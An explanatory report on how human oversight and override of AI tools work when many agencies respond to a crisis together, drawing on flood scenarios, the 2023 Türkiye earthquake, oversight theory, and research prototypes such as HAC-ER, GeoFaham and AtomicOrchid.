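# Human control over AI when many people and agencies respond to a crisis together

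## Crisis response networks and what human control means in them

Emergency services, governments and aid organisations use artificial intelligence to transcribe emergency calls, sort messages from the public, map damage and propose what to do next. Human control over these systems means, roughly, that people understand what a system is doing, can reject or change what it proposes, and are accountable for the outcome. This is manageable when one person works with one system, but in a large emergency, hundreds of people from dozens of organisations act at once, often on the same information, and it is much less clear who controls what.

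A crisis response network is the set of agencies, responders, volunteers, companies, citizens and AI systems that act on one emergency and exchange information about it. In a flood, the network includes the dispatchers, who take emergency calls and decide what help to send, along with fire, police and ambulance crews, hospitals, and the officials who can legally order an evacuation. It also includes the electricity company that cuts power to flooded streets, the charities that open shelters, and residents with boats. Many of them work from a shared map, list or dashboard, which emergency services call the common operating picture.

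### Who is in command

Most emergencies are small and have one incident commander, who has formal authority over the response at that incident. In the United States, the standard Incident Command System lets the commander add sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance as the incident grows.

A flood that crosses a county line, or that involves agencies with their own legal powers, needs a unified command, in which the agencies set joint objectives while each keeps command of its own staff. The fire chief and the police chief can agree to clear the east bank by midnight, but neither gives orders to the other's crews. In mutual aid, neighbouring jurisdictions lend crews and vehicles, usually under agreements they signed beforehand. The borrowed crews take their tasks from the local command and remain employees of their home service.

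Some volunteers organise themselves, as many did after the 2021 floods in western Europe. They pick their own coordinators, often in a chat group, and an incident commander has little more authority over them than over any other member of the public. The commander can ask them for help and close a road to them.

Even official bodies work together partly through informal arrangements. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) surveyed public safety organisations in 2023 about how they govern emergency communications. In the resulting *SAFECOM Nationwide Survey* (2024), 27% described informal, undocumented agreements with other public safety organisations in their own jurisdiction, and the same share had published, active agreements with most of them. The question covered communications, not the lending of crews, but AI tools mostly enter crisis response through communications.

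### Where AI can sit: a flood at night

Suppose a river rises overnight above a town, and one duty officer in the county's emergency centre has the authority to order people out of the low-lying streets. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which came from research on aircraft and industrial automation, separates four functions that a machine can take over. These functions help to identify where AI might be used in the officer's work.

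1. Gathering information. Software transcribes the emergency calls, reads the river gauges and collects the photographs that residents post.
2. Analysing it. A model merges forty calls about one flooded underpass into a single entry on the map, and estimates which streets will be under water by three in the morning.
3. Choosing an action. The system issues a recommendation, meaning an output that proposes something to do: evacuate zone 4 by the northern road.
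4. Carrying it out. Software sends the alert to every phone in zone 4 and switches the road signs.

The county can automate these to different degrees. It might hand the first two to software entirely and leave the last two to the officer. This is cautious in some ways, but errors in the first two carry into the last two. If the model has folded a call about a second underpass into the entry for the first, the officer still makes the decision without software, but uses a map that omits the second underpass. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and here the officer reads a list instead of listening to callers.

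Researchers have built prototypes for much of this sequence. Domfeh and Dancy (2025) reviewed 51 studies in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*. They describe drones that listen for screams (gathering), a platform called AIDR that learns from volunteers' labels to classify crisis messages on Twitter (analysis), and DisasterResponseGPT, a language model that drafts response plans within seconds for a person to validate (choosing). Much of this work has not been used in a real emergency, and Domfeh and Dancy call for rigorous evaluation under real-world conditions.

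Emergency call centres have mostly begun by using AI to help take calls. Nashville's emergency communications department has used real-time transcription of calls since June 2024, according to CISA (2025), and the centre for Orleans Parish in Louisiana uses AI for both translation and transcription. Supervisors in North Central Texas were testing a program that flags call-takers who have handled several tragic calls or spent a long time on one very stressful call. None of these tools decides where an ambulance goes, but a mistranslated address could send one to the wrong place.

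*Survey* (Carey, 2026), published on the trade site FireRescue1 in December 2026, reports the most recent adoption figure. In the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, 42% of 911 centres were "using, piloting or evaluating" AI. That category includes centres still deciding whether to buy anything as well as those that transcribe every call with AI, so the share using AI daily is probably well below 42%. The survey also polled individuals, so its figure for centres is indirect. Asked where AI should start, respondents named call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

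911 centres are drawn to AI partly because they are short of staff. In an earlier survey of 1,379 staff, 74% reported open positions and 58% reported difficulty hiring, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. Carbyne's *Third Annual Pulse of 9-1-1 Report Finds Burnout, Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes the survey as a joint project of Carbyne, a software vendor, and NENA, the professional association for 911 staff. Because Carbyne sells to these centres, the survey's findings on openness to AI call for some caution. The vacancy figures are harder to doubt on those grounds, and vacancies matter for human control because an understaffed centre has fewer people free to check what the software produces.

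### In the loop, on the loop, and what counts as an override

Besides the four functions, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-point scale of automation that goes back to Sheridan's work on undersea vehicles in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out that action if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores people.

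Two common phrases mark the boundary in the middle of that scale. A person is *in the loop* when the system needs their approval before it acts, as at level 5. If the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, that person is *on the loop*. This is the case at level 6 and also at level 7, where the chance to intervene comes later.

The difference between having the duty officer in the loop and on the loop matters when the officer is busy. Suppose the system drafts an evacuation alert for zone 4 at night while the officer is on the phone to the hospital. If the officer is in the loop, the alert waits for approval, and residents are not warned until the officer is free. If the officer is on the loop, the alert goes out immediately, and a faulty gauge reading could send several thousand people onto dark roads unnecessarily. Which arrangement is safer depends on which error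 would do more harm and how often the officer will be busy.

A person overrides a system when they reject, change or cancel its recommendation or automated action in a way that takes effect. If an officer says "no, not zone 4" to a colleague, but the recommendation stays on the shared picture where the ambulance service can see it and act on it, the officer has disagreed with the system without overriding it. Cancelling an alert after people have left their homes is at best a partial override. A second message can turn them back, but they have already lost time, and some of them will trust the next alert less.

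### Four conditions for effective oversight, applied to the duty officer

A county could give its officer a clearly labelled "reject" button and still have no real oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a German group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, try to specify what else is needed. They start from the view that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and derive four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a person to oversee effectively.

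The first is causal power, which means the officer must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Watching is not enough, and neither are what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a setting in which other people disregard the overseer's actions by default. In the flood, the reject button is a pseudo-option if the alerting software gets its instructions from a second feed that the button does not affect, and the officer might never find out that pressing it does nothing.

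The second condition, epistemic access, is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The officer needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge does not have to be perfect, and it may be enough to know that the upstream gauge stopped transmitting at one o'clock and that the map has shown an estimate since then. An officer who does not know this sees a blue area with a crisp edge on the map and has no particular reason to doubt it.

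The third condition is self-control, which Sterz and colleagues define as the ability to decide for any available course of action and then follow through. Severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Speed alone does not take it away, and they count a worker who hits a stop button by reflex as having made a real decision. The officer's self-control is threatened by exhaustion in the seventeenth hour of a shift and by boredom on the other three hundred nights of the year, when the river does not flood.

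System designers can do least about the fourth condition, fitting intentions. The officer must want to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. An officer could fail this condition by acting in bad faith, but in a public agency a role conflict seems more likely. If the same officer answers to the county for the cost of false alarms, they have a personal reason to avoid ordering an evacuation. Similarly, Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after every override, and who expect to struggle to justify it, may let a bad output stand.

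Sterz and colleagues also define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so on their account effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the reject button does nothing, the officer cannot reduce that risk and, on this account, is not morally responsible for reducing it, even if the job description says otherwise. The definition is deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. That is reasonable as philosophy, but it gives a county writing a procurement contract no threshold, and the experiments they cite on whether people catch machines' errors have mixed results.

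### Meaningful human control

A related idea, meaningful human control, grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an influential account of it with two conditions, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates for the developers of AI systems. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that if the reasons had been different, its behaviour would have been too. Later work, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises, separates reasons close to the action from more distant ones. The flood system might perfectly track the officer's immediate intention to empty zone 4 but fail to track the purpose of emptying it, because the northern road floods before the houses do. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs the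 system or interacts with it to have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do. An engineer at the software company, rather than the officer, could meet this requirement while everyone on the night shift is guessing at what the system can do. If operators are not at fault, responsibility may then shift to the designers, as *Human-controllable AI* (2025) reports. A system could therefore be under meaningful human control on a given night while the person at the desk is, by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, an ineffective overseer.

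### No single operator

Both accounts are easiest to apply when the system has clear boundaries. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) makes this point about the 2018 account, which it describes as concerned with sharply identifiable systems such as a drone or a tank. A flood response does not have clear boundaries.

Tina Comes, who studies decision-making in crises, built a broader argument on this in 2024. Comes observed that research on automation assumes, often implicitly, a single operator, such as someone steering a vessel or flying an aircraft. A crisis has no single operator. Citizens, volunteers, professionals, companies and politicians all make decisions, often informally, and their actions may support each other, conflict, or compete for the same scarce trucks. Even the four functions become less clear-cut. When a script downloads social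 media posts, the machine gathers the information, but thousands of people supplied it, and some of them will change what they post once they learn that rescuers are reading.

Roles also shift during the response. A volunteer who was filling sandbags at six may be coordinating forty people by ten, and nobody could have anticipated that when listing the software's authorised users. A designer therefore cannot settle in advance which person should approve which action. Standard advice on human-centred design does not help much because it favours small, reversible steps, and many steps in a crisis are large and irreversible.

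Crises also overload decision-makers. In the first hours, they face many decisions with lasting consequences that urban planners would normally spend years on, while working with poor information and under mental and moral strain. Comes concluded that in these conditions people may be unable to control, or potentially override, each AI system they deal with.

Comes makes a conceptual argument and did not measure how many systems an official meets in a night or how often an override fails. The description of earlier research also has exceptions, such as the AtomicOrchid field trials, in which a headquarters and responders on the ground worked with one planning system. But sharing one planning system is still simpler than the county's situation. The officer may satisfy all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for the county's own alerting tool, but none of them for the hospital's bed-allocation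 software, the volunteers' message-sorting bot, or the navigation app that is sending drivers from zone 4 down the northern road. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for the same risk, though for simplicity their definition leaves out responsibility held by a group as such. This is roughly where the "many hands" problem begins, the problem of how to assign responsibility when many people contributed.

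Comes discusses adjustable autonomy as one remedy, in which a system's level of automation changes with the situation. People approve more of its actions when things are calm, and it acts more independently when they are overloaded. With one operator and one machine, this is a simple adjustment, but in a network somebody must have the authority to make it. If the county moves its alerting tool from level 5 to level 6 at midnight, the hospital and the volunteers will start to receive evacuees whom no person decided to send, and they may have had no say in the change or notice of it.

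## How AI turns reports into a shared picture, and what people can no longer see

The duty officer in the flooded county can reject a proposal to evacuate zone 4 because it appears on the screen. But if the software has dropped a call from a family on a roof in zone 6, the officer sees nothing to reject and has no reason to look for the call. The software loses such reports while sorting thousands of them into the shared picture, before it recommends anything, so a stronger right to override recommendations would not prevent the loss.

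Comes (2026) argues more generally in *Sensemaking AI* that when software filters and orders information, it affects what people read, ignore and find important, so control depends on more than who makes the final decision. This argument is theoretical, but researchers have measured how much information goes missing in practice at some of the steps.

### From a message to a mark on the map

Two earthquakes struck southern Türkiye and northern Syria on 6 February 2023 and killed more than 60,000 people. Survivors posted their addresses and needs on social media, sometimes as screenshots of text. Within hours, programmers had started work on a map called afetharita ("disaster map") for rescue teams and volunteers, according to Hugging Face's *Using Machine Learning to Aid Survivors and Race through Time*. *Tweets Under the Rubble* (2023) presented another tool for finding calls for help. *AI-Driven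 Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, by the Qatar Computing Research Institute and the United Nations Development Programme. It is the most useful example here because its developers counted the tool's inputs and tested its outputs.

Such a map can only show places from which reports arrive. The Qatar team gathered 94 million tweets and 3.6 million images within a month, using keywords related to the earthquake. They left Syria out because too little social media data was available from there, although at least 8,476 people died in Syria. Official statistics can have the same gap. Paulus, Fathi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, point to maps of Sierra Leone from the 2014 Ebola outbreak, on which the areas with reported cases match the areas with mobile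 phone coverage. They take this as a sign that poor coverage hampered reporting. (Towns have both more phones and more people to infect, so coverage may not explain the whole match.)

The software then classifies each message, for example as a request for help, a report of a missing person or an offer of shelter. It may be a simple filter that looks for keywords or a language model that follows a written description of what to find. If the message is a screenshot, software first has to read the text from the image. If it misreads a house number, the wrong number goes onto the map with nothing to show that it is an error.

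A request also needs a location. Of the 94 million tweets, about two million named a specific place, such as a province or district, and the Qatar team analysed only those. Most of the other 92 million were probably news, condolences and arguments. But the team would also have missed tweets from people who asked for help without naming their town because they assumed everyone knew it, however good the later steps were.

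The next step is merging reports, and merging too many could remove the second underpass from the county's map. Merging too few is easier to spot, because two crews go to the same address and meet there. Merging also affects priority. If the system ranks incidents by the number of reports, a street with many working phones ranks above a street where the phone mast has collapsed.

Ranking can hide a report without deleting it. A dispatcher who gets through the first 80 requests before the next shift will not see the one ranked 300th.

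The Qatar team's process produced maps that shaded each district from "no reports" to "very high". A district with no reports might be undamaged, have no electricity, or be full of people whose messages the software put in the wrong category, and the shading would be the same in each case. Satellite images can fill some of these gaps because they do not depend on anyone's phone. In the first days after the earthquake, Robinson, Gupta and colleagues used AI on such images to estimate for Türkiye's disaster agency that 3,849 buildings in four cities were damaged or destroyed (*Turkey Earthquake Report*, 2023). An official could have compared those estimates with messages from the same streets, but only in those four cities, and satellite images do not show whether anyone inside a building is alive.

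### A worked example of what a filter hides

In this invented example, a county receives 10,000 messages during a flood, including 200 real requests for rescue. A filter flags the messages that look like requests and discards the rest. Its *recall*, the share of real requests it finds, is 85%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged messages that are real requests, is 40%.

With 85% recall, the filter finds 170 of the 200 requests. These make up 40% of the messages it flags, so it flags 425 in total, of which 255 are false alarms. Nobody reads the other 9,575 messages, which include 30 real requests.

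The county still has good reasons to use the filter. At 20 seconds per message, one person would need about 56 hours to read all 10,000 messages, which is impractical on the night of a flood, but less than two and a half hours to read the 425 it flags. However, the staff will get a misleading impression of how the filter fails, because they see the 255 false alarms and none of the 30 misses. They will probably complain that it flags too much. If the supplier responds by making it stricter, there will be fewer false alarms but probably more hidden requests.

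Now suppose that 50 of the 200 requests are in a second language, in which the filter's recall is only 60%.

| Language of the request | Real requests | Found | Hidden | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main language | 150 | 140 | 10 | 93% |
| Second language | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 170 | 30 | 85% |

The overall recall is still 85%, so a county that asks the supplier for one figure will not learn about the difference. Speakers of the second language send a quarter of the requests, but the filter misses 40% of theirs and about 7% of everyone else's, so they account for two thirds of the missed requests. They may also be less likely to know whom to call when nobody comes.

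One safeguard is to have a supervisor read a random sample of the discarded messages. If the supervisor reads 200 of the 9,575, each of the 30 missed requests has about a 97.9% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 30 are left out is 0.979 to the power of 30, or about 53%, so the supervisor would find at least one only about 47% of the time.

Finding nothing is weak evidence that the filter works. Even if the pile contained 140 real requests, which would put recall at about 55%, the supervisor would find none about one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 30, they would need to read roughly 900 messages, more than twice as many as the filter flagged.

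A targeted sample does much better. If 1,000 of the discarded messages are in the second language, a sample of 200 of them would include at least one of the 20 misses about 99% of the time. But the county has to suspect a problem with that language beforehand, and somebody on the night shift has to be able to read it. The senders could also detect a miss if automatic replies told them whether their message had reached a person. They would then have a reason to try another route, although this only helps while they still have a working phone.

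### Measured recall after the 2023 earthquake

In Türkiye, recall was mostly well below 85%. Al-Emadi and colleagues tested their filters on 500 random tweets from the two million that named a place. Keyword matching found 24% of the general requests for help, 20% of the tweets about shelter and 2% of the reports of missing people. A multilingual language model, Mistral-NeMo, found 48%, 40% and 99%, but about half of the tweets it flagged as help requests or reports of missing people were false alarms.

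Mistral-NeMo dates from 2024, so its scores don't reflect the tools responders had in February 2023, and newer models would probably do better. The sample is small, especially once split into categories. It includes only tweets that had already passed the location step, so the scores leave out any requests lost before then. Al-Emadi and colleagues also report no scores by language, though people in the region write in Turkish, Kurdish and Arabic.

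The comparison between two prompts is perhaps more important for human control than any single score. With a short prompt, the model found 48% of the help requests. With a longer prompt that described each category in detail, it found 23%, about as many as the keywords did, while precision rose from 55% to 69%. In the invented flood, the longer prompt would leave 154 requests hidden instead of 104. Whoever writes the prompt makes that choice, possibly months before the emergency and possibly without realizing it. To control which requests reach the map, an incident commander would need a say in the prompt and the threshold, and would need to see test results for both.

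Citizens' messages can also be wrong, out of date or malicious. Al-Emadi and colleagues recommend checking them against other sources because of the high risk of false reports. If whoever sets up the system makes it wait for a second report, it will remove many hoaxes but also the only message from an isolated house.

### Do analysts correct a picture they know to be wrong?

In January 2020, Paulus and colleagues tested whether experienced people notice the gaps and repair them. Their experiment, held in The Hague, involved no AI. Of the 24 participants, 21 had worked in crisis analysis or decision-making and three were students. They formed three groups, each responsible for one fictional country in an epidemic. The data came from the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, with names and numbers changed.

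The researchers hid the worst-hit district by splitting its figures among the members of each group. In one country, that district was Niprusxem, which had 310 cases over four months. Each analyst's file covered only one of those months. The first month had 5 cases, and even the analyst whose month had the most, 160, would have ranked Niprusxem below at least three other districts. The group could identify the worst-hit district only by merging its files. Similarly, only one member of each group received the number of beds in each treatment facility, while the others had an empty column.

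The analysts had two and a half hours to prepare maps and tables. All three groups noticed that their infection figures differed, and one of them warned the others. Some members suggested merging the data, but no group followed through, and each ended up using one member's incomplete file. In some cases a member uploaded their own file to a shared folder, and everyone worked from it from then on. They then all saw the same figures, which removed the disagreement that had revealed the problem. No group noticed the missing bed numbers.

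Decision-makers then joined the groups and had an hour to place a limited number of treatment centres. They asked good questions early on, including whether they could trust the data, and the analysts admitted that they had worked from different datasets. Members who held the missing figures did not speak up. The discussion moved on to where the centres should go. All three groups based their decisions on the incomplete numbers, and one decision-maker said that "indecision kills".

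In the last part, participants could request further datasets from a list of ten one-sentence summaries, five supporting their choice of priority district and five opposing it. On average they chose 2.94 supporting and 1.82 opposing datasets, a statistically significant difference in the 17 responses analysed. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that fits what one already believes.

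The experiment is small and has no comparison group that was given more time, so it cannot show that urgency caused the failure. The preference for supporting datasets is also modest, as participants asked for some opposing ones. The results of the first two parts are harder to dismiss, because experienced people knew their data was incomplete, had the missing pieces in the same room, and still relied on the wrong figures. Warning officers that a map may be incomplete is therefore probably not enough, and somebody also needs the task of repairing it and the time to do so.

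Software could have merged those files in seconds, so AI might have prevented this mistake. But the groups found the problem by comparing files that disagreed, and if software had merged them badly first, they would have had nothing to compare. When every agency works from one merged picture, the people who might have caught its errors are relying on it too.

### Tracing a plan back to its reports

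Correcting a report is only useful if people can also find the decisions that depend on it. HAC-ER, a prototype disaster response system that Sarvapali Ramchurn and colleagues described in 2016, included a way to find them. Volunteers helped to interpret reports from the public and from trusted organisations, and a machine learning model combined the volunteers' judgements into a map of where help was likely to be needed. Operators used the map to send drones for a closer look, and planning software proposed tasks for responders on the ground.

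Throughout this process, HAC-ER kept *provenance records*, which show where each piece of information came from, who or what changed it, and which later items depend on it. Suppose a message reports people trapped in a school, a drone operator marks the school as a target, and the planner assigns a rescue team. If a police officer then finds the school empty and corrects the report, the software can use the records to find and flag the team's task. The software can also trace the task back, so a team leader who doubts it can see that it depends on one message from an unknown sender. Without these records, the correction would change the map but not flag the task, so the team would still be driving to the school.

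Ramchurn and colleagues developed the parts with experts and volunteers in workshops, laboratory studies and field trials. This is reasonable evidence that the approach can work technically, but not that a real network would keep the records intact. If a volunteer posts a screenshot of the map in a chat group, the people who act on it are outside the chain. A flag on a plan also helps only if someone reconsiders the plan, and the groups in The Hague show that people who know about an error do not always do this.

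Provenance records are better at exposing false reports than at finding missing ones, because a plan links to the reports behind it but not to messages that the filter discarded. To help with omissions, the system would also have to keep the discarded messages and the reason for each rejection, so that a supervisor could later search for everything that a particular rule removed in zone 6. Storing thousands of messages from people in distress would raise privacy problems.

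### Agents that build the map

Engineers fixed the sequence of steps in advance for the systems described so far, but in two systems from 2026, language models choose the steps. An official asks a question in ordinary language, such as which hospitals are near a fire, and a team of AI agents selects the data, runs the calculations and produces a map. These agents are language models that can use tools, such as map databases and satellite image catalogues, over several steps.

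*GeoFaham* (Danish, Hacheme and colleagues, 2026) lists ways such an answer can look right but be wrong. The agents may use the outline of the wrong disaster, or a county boundary when they need the flood boundary. They may pick satellite images from the wrong dates, or calculate distances in a coordinate system that distorts them. They may also build on a layer that they planned in an earlier step but never produced. None of these mistakes necessarily causes an error message.

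GeoFaham, a system built by Danish and colleagues, splits the work among four specialised agents under a coordinator. Before each step, the coordinator checks that the earlier steps are complete, that the required layers exist, and that their areas, dates and coordinate systems fit the calculation. Danish and colleagues compared GeoFaham with three general coding agents on 40 tasks based on 17 real disasters. GeoFaham scored 0.940 out of 1, and the best of the others, OpenAI's Codex, scored 0.879.

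GeoFaham's lead over the general agents was largest in choosing the right data and in handling place and time. It scored 0.918 on handling place and time, almost 14 points above the best competitor. It was slightly behind on code correctness, at 0.922 against 0.934. An expert who reviewed only the general agents' code would therefore have missed much of their disadvantage.

Danish and colleagues also counted execution errors in different versions of GeoFaham. With an older model, GPT-4o, in every role, errors occurred in 61% of runs, and the system recovered from about 90% of them. With the newer GPT-5.1 in every role, errors occurred in 29% of runs, and the system recovered from all of them. Recovery means that the run finished without an unresolved technical error, so the answer could still be wrong.

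*GeoDisaster* (Hasan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 2,921 tasks, including counting damage and choosing safe roads through a flood. It reports error rates by type for the 292 tasks held back for testing.

| Result on GeoDisaster | GPT-5.5 alone | Agent team before training | Agent team after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 23% | 90% |
| Wrong choice of tools | 79% | 93% | 1% |
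| Constraint violated | 29% | 82% | 11% |
| Faulty summary of the results | 18% | 70% | 8% |
| Run abandoned | 0% | 50% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 completed every run and never got the output format wrong, but 38% of its answers were incorrect. An officer would have received a complete, well-formatted answer even when it was wrong. The 79% error rate for tool choice probably overstates the problem. For the single models, it is 100% minus the share of runs that matched the reference tools, so a valid but different route may count as an error. Dividing the work among several agents did not help by itself. The untrained team did far worse than GPT-5.5 alone, though the team used a much smaller model.

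Training reduced almost every type of error. The most common remaining errors were violated constraints and faulty summaries, and the summary is the part a busy official is most likely to read. The 90% is probably optimistic for a new disaster, since Hasan and colleagues trained the team on tasks from the same collection as the test tasks. Both benchmarks used a language model to grade the results, and GeoDisaster's grader, GPT-5.5, was also one of the models being tested.

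GeoFaham stores every intermediate layer with its source, area and dates, so an analyst can open the flood outline behind an answer and see that it is two days old. HAC-ER's provenance records offered something similar, but GeoFaham's store covers only a single session, so analysts would need some other way to apply a correction that arrives the next morning to the previous day's map. They also can't trace an answer back further than the data the agents received. If a layer contains the county's filtered rescue requests, an analyst can trace the answer to that layer but will find no sign of the 30 requests that the filter hid.

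## Who can override a recommendation

Suppose the call from the roof in zone 6 does reach the map, and the system recommends sending a boat crew. At least four parties could override that recommendation, each in a different way. A crew member can refuse to go. The duty officer can send another crew. The neighbouring fire service that lent the boat can recall it, and the software company can switch the system off for every county that uses it. If the county's procedures specify only that staff can override the AI at any time, it is unclear which of these things staff can do, and to whom.

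### What "override" can mean

People who reject their own task often have information that the software lacks, such as a blocked road or an injured knee. Editing somebody else's task is riskier, because the editor may send a crew into a street the editor can't see. Approval comes earlier than either, because no recommendation goes out until somebody approves it. A pause can hold back all new recommendations, or protect one task from changes while the software re-plans everything around it. Stopping the system ends its recommendations. Changing a setting, such as how much danger the planner accepts to save time, affects every later recommendation, and the night shift may never learn that it was changed.

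Each power also has a scope. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which language-model agents turn spoken or written orders into drone flights for search and rescue. The operator previews and approves each action before the drones move. Merritt and colleagues argue that operators should also be able to redirect one drone, a few of them or the whole group. They warn that larger fleets can make it unclear who approved what.

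The table illustrates one way to distribute the powers in the flooded county. A real county would have to settle each cell with its partners.

| Power | Field responder | Headquarters | Partner agency | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one's own task | Yes | Not applicable | Yes, for its own crews | No |
| Edit another's task | No, but can ask | For county crews | For its own crews | No |
| Approve before sending | No | Yes | If the task uses its crews | No |
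| Pause | Own task only | Yes | Tasks that use its crews | Only for a technical fault |
| Stop the system | No, but can report a fault | Within the county | Can disconnect its own staff | For every customer |
| Change settings | No | Those agreed beforehand | Through a joint agreement | Most of them, through updates |

The vendor may stop the system for reasons unrelated to the flood, so its power to do so is easy to overlook. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and access returned in stages until 1 July. Perez does not mention any emergency centre that lost a tool, but a county whose software ran on one of these models could have been without it for up to 19 days because of a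 dispute it had no part in.

A county that stops its own system also has to know when it may restart it. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven have binding requirements for stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

Stopping the software also does not call back crews who are already on the road. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a rollback needs a defined safe state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. An automatic kill switch is also limited to events that somebody specified in advance.

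Even when anybody may stop a system, there is reason to name somebody whose job it is to stop it, because the others may not act. Escalators, for example, have a red button that any passenger may press. Perez recounts an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where an escalator trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. One accident is weak evidence of how often people fail to act.

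### When two agencies override in opposite directions

In another invented case, the county's system recommends at 1:30 a.m. that a care home in zone 4 evacuate at 2:30. The plan needs two county buses, and an ambulance crew for the eight residents who cannot sit up. The ambulance service thinks moving these residents at night is more dangerous than keeping everyone on the upper floor, so it changes the recommendation to "stay until daylight". Four minutes later the fire service, whose crew has just seen water on the northern road, changes it to "leave now". Both agencies acted within their authority, and under a unified command neither can give orders to the other's staff.

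The outcome then depends on a software rule that the agencies may never have discussed. If the latest change takes effect, the buses set off because the fire service made its change second, while the ambulance crew may stay away because it is still relying on its own edit. If the software treats both changes as binding, it finds no plan. It could also freeze the recommendation and show both changes to both agencies. Even this gives the ambulance service what it wants until the road floods and removes the choice, because the residents stay where they are in the meantime.

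Freezing is probably still the best first step if the agencies have already agreed on the steps that follow. Each agency's change should bind only its own crews. It should also include a reason, because the ambulance service did not know about the water on the road. A named person then has to decide before a deadline. Here that would be the duty officer, who can order people out of the building but cannot order the ambulance crew to drive. The officer might load the buses immediately with the residents who can sit, and ask the ambulance crew to stay upstairs with the other eight. Neither agency's change included this plan, and the two agencies and the officer would probably find it faster by phone than through the software.

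### How the AtomicOrchid planner works

Some of the most detailed evidence on overriding a planner comes from AtomicOrchid, a game that British researchers designed after consulting emergency organisations. Players run around a university campus with smartphones while a virtual radioactive cloud spreads across it. They act as medics, firefighters, soldiers or transporters and carry virtual targets to safe zones before the cloud arrives. Each target needs two people with the right roles. Only headquarters sees the whole cloud. Players see a radiation reading at their own location, lose health points when exposed, and "die" if they run out of points.

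*Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* (Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, 2015) describes planning software that assigns teams of players to targets. For each target, the software lists the teams that could rescue it and estimates each team's value by simulating the rescue many times, adding up the rewards, and including an estimate of what the players could still achieve afterwards. A team that would have to walk through the cloud gets a low value. The planner then chooses the combination of teams with the highest total value, assigning at most one team to each target and at most one target to each player. A separate step finds each player's route.

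The values are estimates because the problem is too large to solve exactly. With eight players and 17 targets, there are more than 10^400 possible situations.

A small invented example shows what a rejection does. There is one player in each role, and there are four targets.

| Target | Team it needs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Medic and firefighter | 9 |
| Fuel | Soldier and firefighter | 6 |
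| Animal | Medic and transporter | 5 |
| Other resource | Soldier and transporter | 4 |

The four players can rescue two targets at once. The victim and the other resource are worth 13 together, and the fuel and the animal are worth 11, so the planner chooses the first pair. If the firefighter rejects the victim, the planner adds a constraint that this firefighter cannot go to this victim and solves the problem again. The best plan is now the fuel and the animal, so one player's rejection gives all four players a new task.

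If the medic then rejects the animal, the best plan is the fuel alone, worth 6, and the medic and the transporter have nothing to do. If the soldier then makes two more rejections, no plan is left. Ramchurn and colleagues warn that repeated rejections can have this effect, and suggest that a person should encourage players to justify their rejections or to reject less often.

With this planner, rejecting one's own task can also rearrange everyone else's work, although it looked like the most limited power in the county's table. The constraint also doesn't include the reason for the rejection, so if the firefighter refused because of a blocked road, the planner might send another firefighter down the same road.

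### Rescues with and without the planner

Ramchurn and colleagues recruited 24 people, mostly students, for three 30-minute sessions with eight players each. A different member of the research team ran headquarters in each session. The players saved 8 targets in the session without the planner, and 12 and 11 in the two sessions with it. They also finished in better health with the planner, averaging 91 and 72 points out of 100, compared with 40 without it, when one player "died".

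These results are encouraging, but they compare two groups with one, and a single slow or disorganised group could account for much of the difference.

The session without the planner also shows that headquarters had little control before any AI was involved. Headquarters sent 43 instructions about tasks. The players discussed 15 of them, and only two led to a rescue. The players chose the other six rescues themselves. When the planner took over the assignments, headquarters mostly sent warnings about the cloud and safe routes instead.

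Players rejected 11 of the planner's tasks over the two sessions. In every case, the task would have split an existing team or paired the player with somebody farther away. The proposed partners were on average 86 metres apart for rejected tasks and 12 metres apart for accepted ones. After nine of the rejections, the next plan fitted the player's current team. After the other two, the player had to reject again to get the desired task.

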